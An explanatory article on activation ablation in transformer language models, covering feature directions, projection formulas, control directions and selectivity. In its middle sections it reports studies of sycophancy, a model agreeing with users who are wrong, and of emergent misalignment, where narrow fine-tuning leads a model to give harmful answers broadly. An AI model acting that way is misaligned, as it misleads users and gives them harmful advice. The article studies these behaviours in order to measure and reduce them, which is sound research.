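# Activation ablation as evidence for localised features in transformer language models

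## What is a candidate feature direction, and how is it ablated?

Activation ablation tests what an internal part of a neural network does. Researchers disable the part while the network runs, then compare the output with that of the intact network. The idea comes from neuroscience, where brain lesions have long served as evidence about the function of the damaged area. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe how researchers first removed nodes from artificial networks at random, which showed that performance tends to decline gradually rather than collapse, and later removed nodes suspected of a specific job. In language models, researchers now often remove a direction instead, which is a single line through the space of the model's internal activations. Suppose the model picks wrong verb forms once a direction is removed. Whether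 this shows that the direction was the model's feature for grammatical number depends on what a direction is and exactly what the researcher removed.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, walk through the process in Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. "The man I saw yesterday" becomes five tokens. For each one the model looks up a vector of 512 numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions, and they are the only place where information crosses from one position to another. Its feed-forward network works on each position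 separately. After layer $\ell$ the vector at a given position is therefore

$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell},$$

where $a^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention heads and $m^{\ell}$ that of the feed-forward network. This running sum is the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. At the end the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

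Because each component adds its output to the vector, the final scores are a sum with one term for each component (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Addition also makes it easy to intervene, since a researcher can subtract part of the vector at one layer and all later components will compute with what is left.

Grammatical number is a good running example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" more probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) say in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that any mechanism for this has to register the number of the subject, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and make the matching verb form more likely there. So the number of "keys" must be in the residual stream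 in some form, first at "keys" and later at "cabinet".

### Properties as directions

Most ablation work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, a plural subject shows up as a large component along some direction, which may involve all 512 numbers in the vector. A single entry usually doesn't correspond to a single property, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite one in an image classifier that is highly active for lipstick and for wild boars. Early support for the hypothesis came from arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman".

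In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which transformers arrange in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because a single positive case satisfies it, and plurality in the last layer of Llama 2 7B is one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. The 
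claim that number has a direction is therefore incomplete without these details, as is any ablation result built on it.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the hypothesis as an equation:

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m.$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly property $i$ is present in the text and $a_i$ is its representation vector. The equation allows $m$ to exceed the number of dimensions. When it does, the model holds the properties in superposition, meaning that their vectors cannot all be at right angles and some overlap. This can still work because any one stretch of text has only a few active properties. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to recover them all by a linear readout, within a fixed error. For a given $k$, the number of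 features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the overlap causes interference, in which the readout of one feature picks up a little of the others.

### Three ways to find a candidate

A candidate direction is a unit vector $v$ proposed to represent a property. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) groups the methods for finding one into those that contrast sets of inputs, those that optimise for an effect on the output, and those that learn features without labels.

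The simplest contrast is the difference between class means. To find a direction for grammatical number, researchers record the residual stream at the same layer and position for many sentences with plural subjects and many with singular ones, average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. If the groups differ only in number, every other term in the equation above cancels, and the direction points along the representation vector for number. If the plural sentences also mention people more often, the direction includes a component for mentions of people too.

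A second candidate is the weight vector of a linear probe, a classifier trained to predict "singular" or "plural" from the activation. This direction can also reflect properties that only correlate with grammatical number, because the probe is trained to use anything that helps prediction.

The third source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns $h$ into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by that entry's own decoder vector and adds up the results. Each decoder vector is a candidate direction. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the outputs of Pythia-70m's attention and feed-forward parts, and their larger dictionaries had 32,768 entries. Training uses no grammatical labels, so the researcher has to look afterwards for entries that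 separate plural from singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found several, including one that seems to mark only human plurals such as "children", so there may be no single direction for grammatical number.

A difference of means and a probe can give different directions even under ideal conditions, because the first estimates the vector the model uses to write a feature and the second estimates a vector that reads it. Suppose the model writes number along (1, 0) and a second property along (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads number without interference must be orthogonal to the second vector, so it points along (1, −0.75) rather than (1, 0). Garg and colleagues show that, in general, accurate readout requires each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' representation vectors, although the representation vectors can overlap heavily with one another.

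### The projection formula

Projection ablation subtracts from an activation its component along the candidate direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how much of $h$ lies along $v$. Take $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and suppose a plural sentence produces $h = (2, 1, 5)$. Then $h \cdot v = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$, so ablation subtracts $2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$ and leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6, 5)$. Now suppose the singular version of the sentence produces $(-0.4, -2.2, 5)$, whose component along $v$ is −2. Subtracting that component also gives $(0.8, -0.6, 5)$, so the two sentences now have the same activation at this position and layer. They may still differ elsewhere, since other positions also contain the information and later attention heads can copy it from there.

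Ablating $v$ can also change other properties whose directions overlap with it. In the same example, suppose a second property has the direction $w = (1, 0, 0)$, so that $w \cdot v = 0.6$. The ablation reduces the plural sentence's component along $w$ from 2 to 0.8, although it was meant to remove only the component along $v$. A property along $(0, 0, 1)$, at right angles to $v$, keeps its value of 5.

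Ablating along a probe's direction can also make one property look like another. In the two-dimensional example above, the probe's unit vector is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting it out of number's own vector (1, 0) leaves (0.36, 0.48), which lies exactly along the second property's vector. The number probe's output is now zero, but part of the number signal remains and looks like the second property.

The formula sets the component to zero. Researchers can instead substitute an average value or the value from another sentence, and the choice can change the result.

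### Sensitivity, completeness, selectivity, stability

Sensitivity is how much the target behaviour changes under ablation. For grammatical number, Yao and colleagues measure the gap in log probability between the right verb form and the wrong one, so zero means no preference. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, the gap averages 3.48. When they replaced the value of one dimension within the 256-dimensional output of a single attention head with its average, the gap fell to 1.01, a loss of 71 per cent. Doing the same to the other 255 dimensions left it at 3.64. This dimension is a direction inside one head's output, before that output joins the residual stream, but the same reasoning applies to directions in the residual stream. They had found the dimension by training it to control the verb, so the large effect is partly a result of that selection, even though the test sentences were new.

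Completeness measures how thoroughly an ablation removes a property from the representation, rather than how it changes the model's behaviour. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure it with a separate validation probe trained on unablated activations. If the removal is perfect, the probe should assign 50 per cent each to singular and plural. For a property with two values, completeness is $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to "plural", so a probe that is still 90 per cent confident gives a completeness of 0.2. They tested iterative nullspace projection, which projects out one probe's direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. In the final layer of BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, the method's completeness was only 0.33 at the setting that best balanced completeness against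 selectivity. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is partly because every subject in an English sentence has number, so the validation probe was never trained on vectors without it.

Selectivity is the degree to which an ablation affects only its target. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the target is the grammatical number of "boy", and the number of "keys" should stay unchanged. Canby and colleagues score selectivity as one minus the normalised change in a probe's output for "keys" after the intervention. Off-target effects can also be measured in the model's behaviour. For example, ablating number should not affect the model's choice of tense. Testing a single off-target property is weak evidence of selectivity, because a direction can leave that property intact while disturbing many others.

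Stability is how well the result repeats across data, wordings, refitted directions, random seeds and models. When Yao and colleagues refitted their dimension three times, the loss was 70.9 per cent with a standard error of 0.03 points, which is excellent stability across refits of one direction in one finished model. But in every model they examined, the set of three leading attention heads changed between early training and the end.

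### Affecting, localised, dedicated

It is easy to confuse three claims when reporting a successful ablation. One is that the behaviour is sensitive to the direction, meaning that ablating the direction affects the behaviour more than ablating control directions in the same way.

Another is that the feature is localised, meaning that an identifiable direction carries it over a bounded range of layers. Testing this requires comparing different places in the model. The evidence for number is mixed. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found an attention head that writes the subject's number in a single direction. But *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports that BERT encodes number at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In between, the encoding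 is spread over several positions, particularly when the sentence has more than one cue to number. Directions can also drift from layer to layer (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

The strongest claim is that the direction is dedicated, meaning that it serves mainly one property. A direction can affect behaviour and have a known location without being dedicated. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe an SAE feature in the first feed-forward output of Pythia-70m that helps cause plural verbs and activates distinctively on *animate* plural nouns. Ablating it would shift verb agreement, but calling it "the plural feature" would still be wrong, or at least too narrow.

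### Three criteria for representation

Saying that a model has a feature for number usually implies that it represents number. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for representing a property: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner report that mainstream philosophical theories of representation require all three.

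A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner give the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a real case in Pythia-70m, where more features mark plural nouns than have any effect on the verb.

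Ablation can test whether a model uses a piece of information, if certain conditions are met. Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information for every plausible way the later layers could decode it, leave information about all other properties roughly unchanged, and degrade the output in an expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, removing information about grammatical number should bring each to about 50 per cent. A shift to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would be the wrong kind of damage, because it changes tense and preserves number. The expected change also depends on how the model encodes number. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing plural features made the model produce singular verbs, while removing the corresponding singular features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and leaves singulars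 largely unmarked. With this encoding, an activation with its number removed looks like a singular one, so an even split is the wrong prediction.

Ablation cannot test for misrepresentation. Harding tests for it by taking inputs on which the model fails, pushing the activation towards the *true* value and checking whether the output improves. The remaining agreement errors of Pythia-1b would suit this test because they occur where a noun of the opposite number intervenes. For example, one could set the number component to plural after "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether the model then prefers "are". Not everyone requires this third criterion. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four jointly sufficient conditions (information, exploitability, a contribution to robust behaviour, and a causal role in the mechanism behind it), and none of them mentions error.

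## What does a change in behaviour after ablation establish?

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, sometimes asks questions instead of writing what was requested when the request is slightly misjudged, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) counted 42 such responses to 100 requests and tested whether the behaviour depends on a single direction.

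The test has three arms. Jalal-Kamali split the requests into halves and fitted a difference-of-means direction to one half, contrasting requests that drew questions with the rest, at the last token of the prompt in layer 40. The model then responded to the other half three times: intact, with the fitted direction projected out at all 80 layers, and with a random unit vector projected out in the same way. Afterwards the halves swapped roles. A panel of language models labelled the responses, and these are the numbers that asked questions instead of answering:

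| Arm | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction ablated | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Every request went through all three arms, so the changes on individual requests are also informative. If the ablation only added noise, it should start questions about as often as it stops them. In the first half, ablating the fitted direction stopped the questions for 14 requests and started them for 2 (p = 0.004). In the second half, it stopped them for 18 and started them for none. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 responses in one half and 44 in the other, but it did not affect whether the model asked questions.

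So the behaviour is sensitive to the fitted direction, and removing an arbitrary one of the model's 8,192 dimensions does not have the same effect. However, the fitted direction may simply hold more of the activation than a random one does, and removing that much of the activation in any direction might stop the questions. The random-direction control can't rule this out.

### How much a random direction removes

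The size of the change that a projection makes depends on how much of $h$ lies along the direction, and for a random unit vector $r$ this is very little. The squared components of $h$ along any $d$ perpendicular axes add up to $\|h\|^2$, and a random direction favours none of them, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h \cdot r)^2\right] = \frac{\|h\|^2}{d}.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$, a common width for models of about 8 billion parameters, a random direction contains on average 0.024 per cent of an activation's squared norm. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, the figure is 0.012 per cent, or about 1.1 per cent of the activation's length. The median length at layer 40 is 12.1, so projecting out a random direction there typically moves the activation by about 0.13. By comparison, when Jalal-Kamali added multiples of the fitted direction at that layer, the smallest push had length 3. It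 raised the rate of questions from 40 to 50 per cent in one direction and cut it to 16 per cent in the other.

Fitted directions usually account for much more than $1/d$ of the variance in the activations. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, scored 636 sentences from −5 (despair, self-blame) to 5 (compassion, peace) and fitted a direction to the scores in each of five text models. The fitted directions accounted for 1.63 to 4.82 per cent of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.049 to 0.259 per cent, matching $1/d$ for these models' widths. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the widest of the five, the fitted direction accounted for about a hundred times as much variance as a random one.

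This also distorts a ratio that papers often report, the effect of ablating the fitted direction divided by the effect of ablating a random one. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ran a random-direction control on 472 concept-model pairs, drawn from 17 concepts and 29 models. Henry measured how far apart the final-layer activations were for sentences with and without the concept, relative to the spread within each group. Ablating the fitted direction reduced this separation by 66.3 per cent on average, while ablating random directions reduced it by 0.07 per cent. The median ratio was about 2,550. But the ratio grew almost exactly in proportion to the model's width, because doubling the number of dimensions halved what a random direction removes and so doubled the apparent specificity. Henry therefore declines to treat the ratio as an effect size.

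Henry relies instead on a count that doesn't depend on width. In all 472 pairs, ablating the fitted direction reduced separation more than ablating any of ten random directions. That is good evidence that projecting out an arbitrary direction doesn't destroy the separation. It is a little weaker than it sounds, because Henry had already excluded the 21 pairs in which ablating the fitted direction failed to reduce separation, most of them from two GPT-2 models. Separation is also a property of the activations, and no one in this study checked what the models wrote after ablation.

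A control subspace has the same weakness as a single control direction. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a model that gives harmful answers to many kinds of questions after training on bad advice in one narrow area. Nadaf found a few directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and projected them out throughout that training. The share of harmful answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, but was 27.5 per cent with a random subspace of the same number of dimensions. Projecting out the original subspace only after training, as the model wrote, removed 36.0 per cent of the harmful answers, while projecting out the random one increased them by 1.6 per cent.

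Ablating a random subspace of rank $k$ removes $k/d$ of the squared norm, so in this model, where $d$ is 5,120, ablating even four random directions removes less than 0.1 per cent. Nadaf concedes that the control matches the rank, the layers and the operation, but not the share of the residual stream that the persona subspace carries, and that the study includes no control matched for usage. However, the coherence of the model's answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 on a scale of 100, which counts against the idea that the ablation merely damaged the model.

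A usage-matched control would be a direction $c$ with the same average squared component as the candidate, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h \cdot c)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(h \cdot v)^2\right].$$

Few such directions exist, because variance shares along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 100 per cent. At most 20 perpendicular directions can each account for 4.82 per cent. A direction with that much variance probably also carries information the model uses. A good control therefore can't be meaningless like a random vector, and researchers have to decide which of the candidate's properties it should share.

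### Matching the size of the disturbance

The easiest property to share is magnitude. Instead of projecting out a random direction, the researcher measures how much the real ablation removes at each token and subtracts a vector of that length along $r$:

$$h' = h - |h \cdot v|\,r.$$

This is no longer an ablation of $r$, because it usually leaves the activation with a larger component along $r$ than before. But it does show the effect of a disturbance of this size in an arbitrary direction.

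Equal length still doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, since later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the effect on the output instead. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention on neutral text. If the intervention adds $c\,v$ to the activation and $c$ is small, the divergence is roughly

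$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^{\top} F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to a small push in each direction. Two unit vectors can have very different values of $v^{\top} F v$, so each needs its own $c$ to reach the same divergence.

SteerCheck uses activation steering, which adds directions rather than removing them. It is still worth examining in detail because it compares three kinds of control at the same dose and measures how much each control resembles the direction it is meant to test.

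### SteerCheck and its three families of controls

The main experiment concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Luo and colleagues took pairs of contrasting examples, computed the difference between the two activations in each pair at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, and averaged the differences to get the steering direction. They added it at every token after the prompt and measured how far the model's preference between two answers shifted on each of 128 test items. They repeated this with 960 control directions, using only neutral prompts to set each one's strength so that the KL divergence fell between 0.09 and 0.11.

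The 960 controls come from three families of 320. Isotropic controls are ordinary random directions. Subspace controls are random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most (their top principal components), so they lie where the model's activity is. Sign-randomised controls reuse the real data: they flip the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging,

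$$v_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\, d_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1,$$

which keeps the sentences and the procedure but scrambles which member of each pair counts as sycophantic.

The real direction shifted the preference by 4.23. The table compares this with the controls. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Control family | Effect at the family's 95th percentile | Controls that beat the real direction | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
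|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Random directions also have an effect when the dose is equal. The isotropic controls had nothing to do with sycophancy, but their mean effect was 1.12, or 26.5 per cent of the real direction's effect. Random directions did almost nothing in the three-arm tests above, surely in part because their dose was almost zero.

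The number of controls limits how small the p-value can be. With $B$ controls, the minimum is $1/(B+1)$, so Henry's ten controls could never give a p-value below about 0.09 for a single pair. Luo and colleagues wanted a significance level of 0.01 after correcting for three families of controls, which requires at least 299 controls per family. They used 320, and the real direction passed against the isotropic and subspace families but narrowly failed against the sign-randomised one (p = 0.0156).

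That failure is less damaging than it looks, because many of the sign-randomised controls are close copies of the direction under test. A quarter of them have a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it have cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The reason is easiest to see in an extreme case. If every pair gave exactly the same difference, then any pattern of sign flips would yield a multiple of that one vector, and scaling it to a common dose would bring back the original direction or its exact opposite. In the general case, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

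$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}},$$

the root-mean-square component of the differences along their average direction $v$, divided by their root-mean-square length. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more data doesn't help. $A$ was 0.61 in this experiment and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, all of them from two related series of Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

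The p-value remains valid if the two labels in each pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. But a control whose cosine with the tested direction is 0.9 barely represents a different hypothesis. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting $A$ and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value, which takes a few lines of linear algebra and no further runs of the model.

Luo and colleagues also plotted effect against cosine for all 960 controls. Directions with a cosine near 0.3 produced 73 per cent of the full effect, and those near 0.7 produced 91 per cent. Only four of the controls had a larger effect than the real direction, and its exact negative shifts the preference by −3.90, so the effect depends on direction. But the curve is nearly flat at the top, which means a cone of directions works almost as well. Showing that the candidate outperforms random vectors at right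 angles to it is therefore little evidence of where in the cone the model's own feature lies, if it has one. This profile comes from one behaviour in one layer of one model, and they plotted it after seeing the results.

SteerCheck's full criterion requires the direction to beat the controls both on average and on the items where it does worst. It failed the second requirement against all three families of controls: the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.50, a shift the wrong way. To check that the criterion can be met, the study includes behaviours that ought to pass. A direction that makes the model continue English text in French met every requirement in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three passes holds if one allows the labels within a pair to depart modestly from even odds.

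No control direction could have exposed the most instructive failure. Luo and colleagues tested the sycophancy directions on 64 facts, each with a user who was wrong and a user who was right. For both models and both scoring methods, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, but in three of the four combinations it also lowered the score when the user was right. The direction seems to have made the model contradict people, which would look like honesty in a test where every user is mistaken. Human raters then judged freely written answers and found a gain in correct facts for DeepSeek, 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, but no reliable gain for Qwen.

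### From steering controls to ablation controls

Unlike adding a direction, removing one by projection ablation has no strength $c$ to adjust. The data determine how much is removed, so to match KL divergence a researcher has to search for control directions whose removal changes the model's predictions on neutral text by the right amount.

Second, the sign of a direction does not matter in an ablation, because projecting out $w$ and projecting out $-w$ are the same operation. This makes sign-randomised controls more contaminated than they are in steering. In SteerCheck, a control with a cosine of −0.9 pushes the behaviour the opposite way, so it does not match the real direction's effect. In an ablation, it would remove nearly the same component as the real direction. Projecting out a control with cosine $\rho$ to $v$ leaves a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of any signal along $v$. With the cosines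 that Luo and colleagues measured, the average control would delete a third of the target signal ($0.577^2 \approx 0.33$), and about half of the controls would delete a quarter or more.

Contamination of this kind makes the test conservative, so a candidate that still outperforms the controls has passed a stricter test. Zhao ran a related control with ablation, shuffling the scores among the sentences and fitting a new direction to the shuffled scores. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, activations originally predicted 78 per cent of the variance in the true scores. Ablating the real direction reduced this to 27 per cent, while ablating the shuffled one left it at 78 per cent. However, activations varied less along the shuffled directions than along the real one, so this control still doesn't match usage, and it again measures a probe's accuracy rather than the model's behaviour.

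### Other directions from the same dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides another kind of control ready-made, since its dictionary holds thousands of directions learned from the same activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, used these directions to check a proposed way of stopping models from leaking personal data. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented clinical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address, and then trained SAEs at three depths in each model. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of data, they picked the SAE entry that most reduced the log probability of the memorised text on a small set of patients, then tested it on 50 others.

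Their intervention goes further than an ablation. Subtracting an entry's contribution $z_f\,w_f$ (its activation times its decoder vector) once would remove it. Lee and colleagues subtracted it twice:

$$h' = h - 2\,z_f\,w_f.$$

If the entry contributed +3 along its vector, the edit leaves −3, so the later layers receive the reverse of the feature instead of its absence. This reversed input may never have occurred in training, and it alone could cause a drop in log probability. The main control applied a disturbance of the same size at the same tokens along a random direction.

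Ablation succeeded in 17 of the 36 cases when the only requirement was that the log probability of the personal data fall by at least 0.3. Lee and colleagues then added three requirements. The memorised tokens had to move down the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the changes in log probability and rank each had to be at least five times those produced by the random control. Only one case met all the requirements, and lowering the factor from five to two admits only two more.

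In many of the other cases, a random direction did more damage than the chosen one. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, ablating the entry for names lowered the log probability by 2.8, which would look like a strong result on its own, but random directions of equal size lowered it by 7.5. Because random directions might lie outside the region where activations normally fall and break the model for unrelated reasons, Lee and colleagues replaced them with 20 other decoder vectors from the same SAE. All 20 did more damage than the chosen entry.

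The two kinds of control can also disagree. At layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the SAE entry for names had 2.3 times the effect of a random direction of equal size, so it would have passed a lenient version of the first test. But 14 of 20 other decoder vectors from the SAE had a larger effect than the name entry, which makes them the stricter control here. The same entry had also been selected for IDs, phone numbers and email addresses, which counts against calling it a name feature.

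The one clear success was the entry for names at layer 16 of the same Llama model. Intervening on it lowered the log probability by 1.06, compared with 0.001 for random directions of equal size and an average of 0.007 for 20 other decoder vectors, none of which came close. The effect held in all nine prompt formats, including Korean and JSON, and accuracy on three unrelated question sets changed by at most a point. The ratio of nearly 2,000 to the random control is suspect for the same reason as Henry's, because the denominator is close to the smallest change the measurement can register. The comparison with the 20 learned directions is better evidence, and it shows that the criteria can be met. It supports a claim only about doubling back along this direction, since the main experiments never set the entry to zero.

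A follow-up did set SAE entries to zero, using new candidates that the researchers chose by how often they were active just before the personal data. For 146 of the 150 candidates, the memory effect that remained was within a factor of two of what remained after intervening on a random direction. This is weak evidence that the entries are no better than chance, because two interventions that both do nothing would also leave the same memory effect.

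### Random dictionaries

All of these controls compare entries within a dictionary without testing the dictionary itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the dictionary by training SAEs with some components fixed at random values. Their hardest task was causal editing, which aims to change one fact about a subject without disturbing others. For the token "Paris", a learned mask selects which SAE entries to overwrite with their values for "Tokyo". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the local language. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

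An ordinary SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.72, and the best-known random baseline scored 0.73. That baseline is only partly random, because its decoder vectors started at random but could move during training as long as their cosine with the starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Training can therefore account for as much as 36 per cent of each vector's squared length. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder vectors, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, with the maximum for preservation and zero for change, so a truly random dictionary achieves perhaps a third to a half of the trained dictionary's gain over doing nothing.

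Even so, the partly random baseline is a problem for the usual inference. With 73,728 entries to choose from and labelled examples to guide the choice, a mask can produce a working edit by combining vectors that need not match the model's own features. A successful edit therefore shows that the selected entries *together* span a useful subspace, but it is poor evidence that any one of them is a feature.

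### What beating each control licenses

Each control holds some properties of the candidate fixed and varies the rest, and a win licenses a conclusion only about what varied.

| The candidate has more effect than... | Licensed conclusion |
|---|---|
| no intervention | Something in the procedure changes the behaviour. |
| projecting out random directions | The behaviour is more sensitive to this direction than to a typical one, which holds about $1/d$ of the activation. |
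| random directions at equal magnitude or equal KL divergence | The size of the disturbance does not explain the effect. |
| directions within the main activation subspace, at equal dose | Lying where activations vary most does not explain it either. |
| sign-randomised or shuffled-label directions, at equal dose | The labels contributed something that the sentences and the fitting procedure did not supply alone. |
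| other SAE directions at equal magnitude | This entry matters more for the behaviour than a typical learned direction in the same dictionary. |
| the same edit with a random dictionary | Training the dictionary added something that selection among many vectors could not. |

Jalal-Kamali's result supports the conclusions in the first two rows of the table. The next steps would take little extra work, because the activations for all 100 requests already exist. One could shuffle the labels that mark which requests drew questions, rebuild the direction a few hundred times, keep the versions that hold about as much of the activation as the original, and ablate those. If only ablating the original direction reduced the rate of questions, its link to asking questions would be much harder to dismiss. It could still be a direction for noticing ambiguity, or for caution in general, because every control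 in the table changes which direction is ablated but measures the same behaviour.

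## Why does a strong effect not show that a direction is selective?

A strong effect on one task, even relative to a control direction, does not show that a direction is selective, because selectivity is a comparison between behaviours. Suppose that projecting out a candidate direction lowers the log probability of the right answer on task A by 2.0 nats, while projecting out a random control direction lowers it by 0.05. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so the first loss divides the probability of the right answer by $e^{2.0}$, or about 7.4, and the second divides it by about 1.05. The candidate has 40 times the effect of the control, which is good evidence that the model depends on it for task A. But if the same ablation causes a loss of 1.9 nats on an unrelated task B, or 38 times the control, then removing the direction affects both tasks almost equally. The direction may carry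 something that both tasks need, or removing it may simply damage the model.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something close to this in Qwen3-8B, which adapts its answers to demographic cues in the prompt. On prompts with cues to both race and age, ablating the race direction lowered race-tagged content by 0.130 and age-tagged content by 0.104. On prompts that combined gender and age, off-target content fell by 0.128 and target content by only 0.030. In two other models the effect stayed with the target, even though the researchers had tuned the ablation strength only to minimise the target content. They attribute the spillover in Qwen3-8B to overlap between the directions for different cues.

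### Selective activation and selective effect

A direction has selective activation if it is active mainly for one kind of input, and a selective effect if ablating it damages mainly one kind of output. A debate about image classifiers showed why selective activation is not reliable evidence of a selective effect.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied single units, each of which is a direction along one axis of the activation space. They scored how selectively each unit responds with

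$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. They then set units to zero and measured the rise in the network's loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a larger one that sorts photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so the more selective units there mattered *less*. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

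In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but argued that overall damage is the wrong thing to predict. Their network recognised 365 kinds of scene. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. Ablating a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues measured damage by the largest drop in accuracy on any one class, selectivity predicted it well.

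These drops are probably slightly inflated, because each is for the worst of 365 classes and some class will always do badly by chance. However, the damaged classes matched what the units respond to, which chance would not produce. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some not at all.

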